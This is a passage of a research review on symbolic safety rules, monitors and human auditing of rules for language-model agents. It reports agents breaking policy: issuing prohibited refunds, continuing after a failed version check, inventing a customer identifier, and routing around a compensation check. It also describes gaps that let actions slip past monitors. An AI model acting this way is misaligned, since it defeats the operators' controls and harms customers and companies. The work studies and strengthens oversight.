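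The reviewer can still approve a mistake, especially in the vocabulary. In Vatsa and colleagues' running example, band members may download their own album before its release. If the vocabulary records that a user is a band member but not which band they belong to, the policy lets a member of any band download the album. No later check can detect this, because every check uses the same vocabulary. *RAISE* (2026), which trains models to write Cedar policies, has the same limit. Its solver decides exactly whether a policy meets a set of generated checks, but only people and language models reviewing a sample can judge whether those checks match the request.

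A correct specification may still be incomplete. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used a solver to audit controllers that a model had written for a metalworking task. The best controller passed every safety specification but stalled on some unfamiliar targets because of a rounding problem that none of the specifications covered.

### Rules that GPT-5 wrote without correction

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested the rules a language model writes when no checker corrects it. The system responds to incidents after they happen. Each rule contains the name of the tool that triggers it, a description of an incident, and instructions for repairing the damage. The description is a plain sentence, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and the agent's own language model decides whether it is true.

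The researchers first wrote rules by hand for a coding agent, a household robot and an agent that uses a web browser. They then asked GPT-5 to write rules for the same agents. It saw a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and examples of risky tasks from the benchmarks. This table shows how many of the incidents each set of rules detected. (The rates for the handwritten rules come from adding up the paper's counts for each risk category.)

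| Agent | Handwritten rules | GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Household robot | 100% | 96.0% |
| Web browser | 93.6% | 88.6% |

GPT-5's rules were good for a first draft, but the comparison leaves out false positives. The handwritten rules produced none on 85 safe tasks, and Xiao and colleagues warn that some of GPT-5's rules would cause more false positives.

They found that rules could be too specific or too abstract. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects, while a rule that a microwave "may cause a fire hazard" didn't separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Two labeled cases would have exposed these faults. A metal spoon in the microwave is a false negative for the first rule, and a potato, which appears in one of the benchmark's safe tasks, could easily be a false positive for the second.

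Other faults would remain no matter how many labeled incidents were available. Some rules required the agent to restore a deleted file, which was impossible. A checker could catch this only by attempting the repair and inspecting the result. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to validate and correct the generated rules.

### A rare rule that the tests missed

A checker that samples cases can fail in a way that is harder to notice. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that predict what happens in a board game. A language model writes the program, and a planner uses it to look ahead and choose moves. The program passes if it correctly predicts every move and result in a sample of random games.

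The game was a small chess variant with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín left it out of the rules given to GPT-5.4-mini and tested each program on about 40 random games. By the sampling formula, there is a 36% chance that the tiebreak decides none of the games in such a test.

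In 20 runs, nine of the ten programs whose samples lacked the tiebreak passed, and none of the other ten did. The nine won only 34.5% of their games against a planner with the true rules, compared with about 50% for an even match. They were right about nearly every position because few positions involve the tiebreak. When the model's instructions included the tiebreak rule, all 20 programs passed and played almost evenly against the planner.

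This much could happen with any proposer, because a sample without a tiebreak gives no reason to prefer a program that includes the tiebreak rule.

The model didn't learn the tiebreak even when the sample contained it. In 120 further runs with larger samples and two sizes of GPT-5.4, no program included the rule. Aguilar Martín then discovered that the feedback had been cutting off the correct results, so the models had received little of the evidence. With the feedback fixed, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the model corrected everything else and stalled at about 99.9% accuracy.

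The regular-expression experiments went much better, perhaps because the models already knew the language the answer had to be written in. Here the model had to think of counting pieces at move 100. A companion paper, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), suggests that the form of the missing rule matters greatly. It used simulated moving objects and left an obstacle out of the description. When the obstacle was a simple limit, such as a wall at a certain position, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts whose samples included a collision. When it was a region of a plane, such as a disc that freezes anything entering it, the models did not recover the rule in any of 156 attempts. They usually wrote a limit on one coordinate instead.

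The collisions often provided enough evidence to recover the disc. When they came from more directions around it, a three-line curve-fitting program recovered the disc's center and radius from every sample, while the language model recovered them from none. The model found a missing number in all 20 runs when Aguilar Martín told it the region's shape and location. For safety rules with thresholds, these results favor the older approach, in which a person or a model chooses the template and a solver fills in the numbers.

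### What a stronger model can and cannot supply

Stronger models than these may infer more from the same cases, and may write the right rule without seeing any relevant case if the rule is familiar. Aguilar Martín also withheld all the rules of three games, leaving only sample play. Two of five programs for a variant of tic-tac-toe passed the test and were correct, apparently because the model recognized the game. None of the five programs passed for the two less familiar games.

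A model asked to protect an email account would probably block sending passwords to strangers, even without a labeled trace of that happening. But it cannot know that a company requires a manager's approval for refunds over $200 unless someone states the rule or labels a case that shows it. The tiebreak results suggest that stating the rule is more reliable.

Prior knowledge can also lead a language model to add rules that don't exist. In the companion paper, four of the GPT-5.x programs contained an invented barrier. No case in their own samples contradicted it, and three of the four also passed a test on new samples. A weak checker would be just as unlikely to remove an invented restriction from a safety policy, and a reader might find the restriction plausible.

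Better test cases can help where a better proposer can't. For another experiment, Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information and a deliberately faulty program for it. The program passed 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 checks, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. The equivalent for a language agent would be to test rules on traces of its real work and of attempted attacks. The game's true rules supplied the right answers automatically, but a person would have to label the agent's traces.

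## How many real requirements can become symbolic rules

Most experiments so far used requirements that suit symbolic rules, but a company has to start from the requirements it already has, which may be vague or unwritten. Hong and colleagues examined each requirement in agent benchmarks to see whether a program could enforce it. They wrote the checks by hand, so their counts show how many requirements rules can express, not how many of those rules a learning loop would find.

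### Most benchmarks have no written requirements

Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether tool-using language agents are safe or secure, and sorted them by the requirements they give the agent:

| Requirements given to the agent | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 (61%) | The agent should refuse to forge a passport, but its instructions don't mention refusing |
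| Goals with undefined terms | 19 (24%) | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 5 (6%) | The agent can't help if the customer has already flown part of the trip |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 2 (2.5%) | Ask permission before clicking "Create group" |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | – |

When a benchmark has no written requirements, its test cases are the only record of what its designers consider safe. A counterexample loop could use them as labels, but the labels sometimes conflict. In one benchmark, an agent must refuse on privacy grounds when someone asks whether, "considering recent discussions", a sales lead is qualified, but must answer when the same question begins "after assessing recent discussions". The two cases differ only in wording, so a rule that fits both would be useless. The researchers had planned to reconstruct the missing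 requirements for 20 benchmarks, but gave up because such conflicts were common.

All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent test agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. When an agent has a fixed set of tools and tasks, someone can list the requirements in advance. That is much harder for an agent that can run any command or visit any website, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such a list.

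### Which requirements a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues examined two of those five benchmarks more closely, CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car, and the airline part of τ²-bench. They wanted a third domain with higher stakes, so they added MedAgentBench, where an agent works with medical records. It had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis then proposed 5,138 more, which the researchers cut to 38 by sampling and merging.

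The three policies contained 226 statements. The researchers set aside 100 that were background information, were impossible with the available tools, or concerned something the agent doesn't control. They judged that a program could enforce 93 of the other 126, or 74%:

| Domain | Who wrote the policy | Requirements | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | Benchmark designers | 51 | 42 | 82% |
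| Car assistant | Benchmark designers | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | Language models | 57 | 34 | 60% |

They considered six mechanisms, which they illustrate with an airline agent:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking a tool's arguments | Before canceling a ticket, check that it belongs to this user |
| Restricting the output format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
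| Asking the user to confirm | Before a cancellation, the program asks the user directly instead of relying on the model to ask |
| Fixed response text | After a cancellation, show a standard summary instead of one the model wrote |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information-flow control | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |

Checking arguments is enough for about two thirds of the enforceable requirements. The first four mechanisms together cover 88 of the 93. The other five, all from the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

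A simple check may still need information that isn't in the agent's command. To enforce "don't cancel a flight that has already departed", the program has to look up the flight. A loop could therefore learn this rule only if its vocabulary included a predicate that reads the airline's database.

The 74% is probably too high for requirements in general. Hong and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because other mechanisms might enforce more of the requirements. But they chose the airline and car benchmarks because their policies were already checkable, and they asked GPT-5.2 for checkable rules. None of the 126 came from the 68 benchmarks with no requirements or only vague goals. All three domains are narrow, and the model-written policy may not resemble one a hospital would adopt.

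Some enforceable requirements also need expert knowledge before they can be written as rules. When the researchers built the checks, they left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

### Four kinds of requirement that resist

The 33 remaining requirements were mostly of four kinds:

- **Tone and style.** A medical assistant has to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgment.
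- **Unsupported claims.** An airline agent may not give information that came from neither the user nor its tools.
- **Following a procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent has to ask for the user's details first and the trip details second.
- **Common-sense judgment.** "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it."

The procedure looks like an ordering rule, which a monitor can usually enforce, but the agent asks its questions in ordinary messages, so there is no tool call to block. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into stages, with one agent collecting the user's details and a second handling the trip. This enforces the order but requires redesigning the agent.

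For the compensation requirement, they suggest a weaker but exact rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user sends a message consisting of the word "compensation". A program can enforce this perfectly, but the result sometimes differs from the original requirement:

| What happens | Original requirement | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes "compensation" | allow | allow |
| The user writes "I'd like a voucher for this delay" | allow | block |
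| The user writes "I don't want compensation, just rebook me" | block | block |
| The agent writes "Type 'compensation' for a free voucher", and the user does | block | allow |

The second case is a false positive. The company could fix it by telling users which word to type, but that comes close to offering compensation. In the last case, the agent offers compensation unprompted and then gets the user to unlock the tool. The rule also can't stop the agent from promising a voucher in a message without calling any tool.

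The exact rule works well if the company mainly wants to stop the agent from giving vouchers to people who never mentioned them, but it does little if the company doesn't want customers to hear about vouchers at all.

### How monitors enforce the order of actions

Hong and colleagues rarely needed temporal logic, partly because of how they encoded the requirements. Their cancellation check, for example, adds a user ID to the tool's arguments and compares it with the ticket's owner. If nothing else checks where that ID came from, the agent could copy it from the ticket, and the check would pass even though the customer never identified themselves.

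Kamath and colleagues enforce the missing step directly. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for rules about what must come before or after a tool call. In simplified notation, this is one of their rules for a retail agent:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    find_user_id_by_email must have run
    it must have found a user
    that user must own the order
```

Each time the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the trace can still satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can back up and regenerate only the faulty part if the model's internal probabilities are available, but with a commercial model it has to request a whole new call.

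The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. In one of the benchmark's own scenarios, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order, and the model tried to issue it although its instructions prohibited this.

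Some of the rules still depend on what the agent reports. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records approval in the trace. If the agent decides when to call that tool, the solver can confirm only that the agent reported consent, not that the customer gave it. The confirmation mechanism in the table of six avoids this problem because the program prompts the customer directly.

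*VIGIL* applies ordering rules to agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents. One skill from Databricks tells the agent to stop if the company's command-line tool is older than a certain version. The deployment instructions are in a different file that doesn't mention the version. In a recorded run, the version check failed, but the agent continued with its commands. The corresponding rule requires a successful version check before any Databricks command.

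The main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. (These are also favorable cases, because the researchers selected runs whose instructions contained an enforceable rule.)

| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| *VIGIL* | 69 | 8 |
| Language model reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which permits only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 |

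AgentSpec missed more than half of the violations because it judges one proposed action at a time. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, it did almost as well as *VIGIL*. Rules about the order of actions therefore matter much more for some sets of requirements than for others.

The ability to refer to particular files and values also matters. When the rules could refer only to kinds of action, the share of violations caught fell from 96% to 64%.

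The missed violations came from steps that the monitor couldn't observe. In one run, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between those two steps, but the trace recorded only one command.

In a further 216 runs of published skills, *VIGIL* raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. Some violations came from gaps in the skills' instructions. One NVIDIA skill didn't limit how often failed jobs could be resubmitted, so an agent kept sending them to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The monitor could detect it only because the researchers had added their own general rule.

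### Translating a policy into formal rules

Someone also has to translate a written policy into formal rules, and language models make mistakes that are easy to overlook when they do this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in language agents, and identifies this translation as the main bottleneck.

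In the Planetarium benchmark, a model reads a description of a planning problem and writes it in PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers described the right problem. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%. A solver would accept most of the wrong answers and solve a different problem from the one described.

The error rate for model-written safety rules may be lower than the two thirds in these figures. A planning problem has a starting situation and a goal, and one wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong, while a safety rule may be a single sentence. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. For temporal logic, which is closer to these safety rules, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues found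 no study with an error rate below 10% across open-ended tasks.

Results on narrow policies are better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into their rule language. The model's rules contained some unnecessary checks, but an agent using them completed the same number of tasks as one using the handwritten rules. This was one test on one clearly written policy.

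The false alarms from *VIGIL* show how such a translation can go wrong. A language model drafts VIGIL's rules, and a solver applies them. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left "bulk" out of the rule, so the monitor blocked an agent from moving a single meeting. Like VeriGuard's proofs, the solver couldn't detect this kind of mistake. A reviewer could notice the missing word, and one harmless calendar edit would be a counterexample to the rule.

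Only one person did the original screening for the review. When three of the researchers later repeated the search, all three agreed on 11 further studies that belonged in the review, ten of which had been available at the time. The researchers rated the certainty of their nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. Two were rated "moderate". The other seven got the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers.

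### Whether guardrails prevent agents from finishing tasks

One of the claims in the review is that blocking unsafe actions does not lead to safely completed tasks. It comes from a single study, and Hong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran agents with and without symbolic checks on the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
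|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run could break an enforceable requirement. Task completion rose in every row, but the τ²-bench differences are small enough to be chance. The medical result depends on which unchecked agent is used for comparison. One with two general-purpose web tools instead of eight specific ones completed 64% of tasks, which was not significantly different from 67%. So the checks didn't reduce task completion, and on CAR-bench they clearly increased it.

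The researchers suggest that the error messages helped. When a check blocks an action, the message shows the agent which requirement the action would break, and the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report that their verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues explain this by saying that agents found other unsafe routes once the verifier had blocked the direct ones. The study's own figures make that unlikely to be the main reason:

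| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

These agents almost never completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked them. Adding the verifier barely changed how many tasks they completed, and safe completion stayed the same or rose slightly. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error, 21.3% of runs with neither, and 7.7% of runs with both. The clearest drawback was that agents with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

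The two studies also differ in almost every part of their design. Kamath and colleagues provide a useful third case, because they used a symbolic checker on the same retail and airline tasks as Sah and colleagues:

| | Hong and colleagues | Kamath and colleagues | Sah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Airline, car, medical records | Airline, retail | Airline, retail |
| Agent models | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Qwen3 (8B to 32B), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
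| Checker | Program code | Solver with formal rules | The agent's own model with a different prompt |
| After a block | Error message naming the requirement | The model generates another call | The model sees the objection and tries again; after three rejections, the last call goes through |
| What counts as a violation | Breaking a requirement that code can check | Breaking the formal policy | Acting without authentication or consent, or using an invented identifier |
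| Measure of success | Task completed | Task completed without a violation | Both, reported separately |

Weaker models might seem to be the obvious explanation, but they can't be all of it. This is how often the agents of Kamath and colleagues completed a task without a violation:

| Model | Retail, no checker | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no checker | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
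| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, gained more from the checker than the stronger models did. The type of checker also seems to matter. When a language model judged the actions instead, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 7.2% on the retail tasks but rose to 16.8% on the airline tasks.

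The definition of a violation probably explains much of the rest. In the audit by Sah and colleagues, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs on the retail tasks contained invented or unsupported identifiers. In one run, the simulated customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the system accepted it. The verifier's prompt requires it to approve tools that search for a user, so it would have let this call through. The audit therefore counted violations that the verifier had instructions to allow. This could also explain why there were almost no safe successes despite 94% interception. The rule that lets a call through after three rejections can't explain it, because it took effect in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

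The audit may also be stricter than a reader would expect. The paper presents one GPT-OSS-20B airline run as a success because the verifier stopped an improper refund and the agent correctly transferred the customer to a person. Yet the table reports no safe successes for that model and verifier. Either the audit found a violation in this run too, or the run wasn't among the 150 audited.

The clash therefore most likely arises because Sah and colleagues used weak agents, an unreliable checker and a broader definition of a violation. No experiment has changed these one at a time. A direct test would be to give the same agents a symbolic checker and score the runs under both definitions.

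Sah and colleagues still recommend a check, but they would replace the language-model verifier with code that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. For a name or zip code, it would also have to search the customer's messages. Such a rule needs a new predicate, "this value appeared earlier in the session", which is easy to compute. The rule would have stopped the search for John Doe, but it wouldn't stop a customer from giving someone else's details.

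## Whether people can read and correct the rules

A rule can be short, exact and strictly enforced without anyone understanding it. When developers call a rule "auditable", they could mean that a reader can do any of these things with it:

- **Explain:** say why the rule blocked or allowed a particular action.
- **Predict:** tell which other actions it would block or allow.
- **Find faults:** notice that it permits something it shouldn't, or the reverse.

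The email rule shows how these differ. When it blocks a signed contract on its way to the company's lawyers, anyone can explain that it did so because the email has an attachment and an outside recipient. Predicting what the rule will do is harder, because a reader has to think of an email before they can check it. For example, the rule allows an email that links to the customer list instead of attaching it. To recognize this as a fault, the reader also has to know that the company doesn't want the list to leave by any route.

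Someone who answers complaints about blocked actions mostly needs to explain a rule's decisions, while someone who approves a rule before it takes effect needs to predict its decisions and find its faults. The polynomial shields fail even for explanation, because a reader learns nothing from "the polynomial was above zero." Studies of human readers reach very different conclusions depending on which of these abilities they measure.

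### Approving a robot's rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can find faults in rules written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with numbers and time limits. The rules were for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue robot has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots. For example, a rule might require the robot to keep two squares away from every red robot for 30 steps and to reach the flag within that time. That rule is faulty because a robot could obey it and never bring the flag home.

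Most of the 62 participants came from the general public, and some came from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 pairs of a map and a rule, and earned money for correct answers. For each pair, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, no plan could obey it, or some plan could obey it and still lose.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. This is above the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers, but below the roughly 50% they would have scored by approving every rule without reading it, since half of the rules were valid.

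Participants approved rules more often than not, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A safety reviewer who did the same would approve rules that allow unsafe behavior, the ones that most need fixing.

Each rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle.

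Thirteen participants said they knew formal methods well. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). These 13 were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so asking such an expert how sure they are would be little help in deciding whether to rely on their approval.

Professional reviewers might do better, since the participants were new to the game and judging a whole plan is harder than judging a single tool call. But the rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, which Siu and colleagues consider simple compared with what most mobile robots would need.

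They also looked for earlier evidence that people can use such rules. Twenty-five papers from 2012 to 2022 claimed that temporal logic is interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Making reviewers show their work

If people approve rules too quickly, one remedy is to make them work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in a follow-up also called *STL*. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules for a similar game, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

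A control group answered without drawing paths on the map. Two other groups had to draw paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the rule to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed it, a counterexample, to reject it. For one of these two groups, a program checked that each path obeyed the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
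| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. With around 15 people per group, the experiment might have missed a small benefit. Still, drawing paths took nearly twice as long and left accuracy far below an acceptable level for approving safety rules.

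The paths people drew help explain why. In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Understanding a rule also wasn't enough to spot its fault. People who wrongly approved a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. They had understood the rule well enough to draw winning paths, but hadn't found the losing one.

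One participant had a better strategy: imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rule could stop it. The checker in CEGIS does the same thing, and software could help people do it. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers paths that only just obey the rule, since those are likely to expose a gap between the rule and what people want. Signal temporal logic can measure how close a path comes to breaking a rule, much as Jin and colleagues did for the car's speed limits.

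### A formula that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas about a panel of colored lights into English. In the second of four survey rounds, students got 23% of these translations wrong. Researchers, who all had some experience with the logic, got 15% wrong.

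This formula misled people in both groups:

`Red => after(after(after(Red)))`

Here "after" means "in the next state", so the formula says that if the red light is on in state 1, it is on in state 4. It places no requirement on any later state. A common misreading is "whenever the red light is on, it is on again three states later", which would need "always" in front. The two readings disagree on many traces:

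| Red light in states 1 to 7 (off from then on) | Actual formula | "Whenever" reading |
|---|---|---|
| on, off, off, off, off, off, off | forbids | forbids |
| off, on, off, off, off, off, off | allows | forbids |
| on, off, off, on, off, off, off | allows | forbids |

Eight of the 57 students in the second round added an "always" that wasn't there, as did four of the 11 students in the fourth round. Four of the researchers did the same, although each researcher saw only some of the questions.

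This mistake makes a rule look stricter than it is. Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from contacting an outside host right after reading a credential, and someone writes

reads_credential → next(¬contacts_outside)

without a □ in front. The rule then applies only if the agent reads the credential in its very first step. An agent that lists a folder first can read the credential second and send it out third. A reviewer who mentally adds the missing "always" would approve this rule.

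People also misread the word "until". In this logic, "no payment until approval" requires that approval eventually happens, so a session with no payment and no approval breaks the rule. About half of the students in the second round, and nine of the 11 in the fourth, missed this requirement. This matters for enforcement because the requirement is a liveness property, which a monitor generally can't enforce. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), describes another ambiguity, which is whether "x until y" means that x has to stop when y begins. In this logic, x can continue.

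Replacing symbols with English words can create new errors. Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they might in a sentence. The tool accepted this, but in its syntax the formula means that the light is on now and off in the next state. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" in their course, and the board that oversees the Alloy modeling language agreed to make such formulas produce errors.

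### Judging a case is easier than reading a rule

A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 more answers. It compared three tasks: deciding whether a given trace obeys a given formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula from an English description. These are the shares of wrong answers:

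| Group | Judging one trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had studied the logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students who had studied the logic, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly at a temporal-logic symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before any lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The order of difficulty is the same in every row, though the rows aren't directly comparable because the groups answered different sets of questions and many of the researchers had only 15 minutes. Judging a trace is easier partly because a guess is right half the time, but that can't explain error rates of 2% or 3%.

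Writing formulas was the hardest task, even for the researchers. For "Red is on exactly once", 14 people, including some of the researchers, wrote a formula that means "red is on at some point and stays off after that". This allows the light to flash any number of times before that point. If someone wrote "the agent issues exactly one refund" in the same way, the rule would allow ten refunds as long as the agent eventually stopped.

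Training may reduce these errors, but the evidence is limited. After a lecture and some homework, the beginners described formulas somewhat better, even though the second set of questions was harder. They hardly improved at writing formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an online tutor from the list of common mistakes. When a learner picks a wrong formula, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies either that formula or the right one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common mistake was overlooking a missing "always". These figures don't show whether the learners improved.

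### What practitioners thought of AutoSpec's rules

Ma and colleagues report a much more favorable result for the rules that AutoSpec learned from labeled traces. They recruited ten practitioners, each with more than a year of experience with machine-learning systems, and gave them four scenarios, two with a coding agent and two with a robot. For each scenario, the participants saw the trace, the correct label, and the explanations that AutoSpec's rules and a language-model classifier gave for their decisions. They then rated both methods from 1 to 5:

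| Rating | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding why it made the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of modifying it | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants could see which predicate had triggered a rule, and they suggested precise edits. They found the classifier's explanations readable but doubted that changing its prompt would reliably fix a mistake. The gap between the rules and the classifier was therefore larger for modification and trust than for understanding.

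The study measured opinions about explanations, and the participants already knew the right answer. They didn't have to predict what a rule would do on a new trace or pick out a faulty rule. Ma and colleagues also don't report scoring the suggested edits on the labeled traces, as AutoSpec does with its own edits.

The trust ratings call for particular caution. Siu and colleagues' experts were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which people performed very poorly with AI explanations even when they reported more understanding and trust. High trust in a rule is useful only if people would trust a faulty rule less, and this study didn't test that.

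In another recent study, *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers reviewed five versions of the specification for each of 14 functions, including a reference version, without knowing where each came from. They rated SpecSyn's machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Hiding the source removes one kind of bias, but these were also ratings rather than a count of the faults people caught.

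### Why both results can be right

The practitioners' ratings and the robot experiments are compatible. A person can see exactly why a rule blocked an action, prefer that to a language model's explanation, and still fail to notice what else the rule allows. The practitioners also compared two methods, while Siu and colleagues checked whether answers were correct, so rules could be much easier to understand than a classifier and still be too hard to validate.

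AutoSpec's rules also differed from the robot rules in that they judge single events rather than whole plans. A rule with four predicates has only 16 possible cases, and a program could print them all for a reviewer. A 30-step plan with just two choices per step allows about a billion possibilities. People might therefore find faults in AutoSpec's rules far more often than they did in the robot rules, but none of these studies measured this.

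A simple experiment could test whether people can spot faulty rules. Researchers could plant faults in half of a set of learned rules, show practitioners the rules without labels, and count how many faulty ones they approve. Researchers could also show the same practitioners the classifier's decisions on new traces, to see whether they catch more mistakes by reviewing rules or decisions.

### Showing people cases instead of formulas

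Since people judge single traces better than they read formulas, a tool could choose traces for them to judge. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses language models to translate a written requirement into temporal logic. It then converts alternative translations into automata and finds sets of traces that one translation accepts and another rejects, much as Liu and colleagues' checker compared a candidate pattern with its target.

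For the credential rule, one translation might include "always" and another might leave it out. The trace "list a folder, read a credential, contact an outside host" satisfies one translation and violates the other. The reviewer only has to say whether the agent should be allowed to do this, and doesn't have to notice a missing symbol. In learning theory terms, the tool has turned approving a rule into answering a membership query.

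The method can't help if every translation contains the same mistake, because the translations then agree on the traces that would reveal it. It also doesn't remove human error, since even the researchers in the follow-up misjudged 8% of traces. But after their experiment, Siu and colleagues similarly recommended letting people choose among several rules instead of approving one, and showing example runs beside each rule.

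*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers explanations and timelines as alternatives. In the explanations, a language model links each part of its formula to a phrase in the requirement. This could make an omission easier to spot, but if the model has misinterpreted the requirement, its explanation may hide the mistake.

### Amazon's policy tools

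Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells tools that make the customer part of the checker. One of them, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a language model's answers with a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a policy consists of formal rules and a list of variables, with custom types if needed. AWS's documentation describes how customers test one:

1. The service generates scenarios from the policy's rules.
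2. The customer reviews them, and gives a thumbs-down and a comment to any that look wrong.
3. The service uses these comments to propose changes to the rules and variables.
4. The customer reviews the changes and accepts them.

Suppose a store allows refunds for 30 days, but the translated rule has no time limit. The service might show a scenario in which a customer gets a refund after 45 days. A store manager could reject that scenario without reading any logic.

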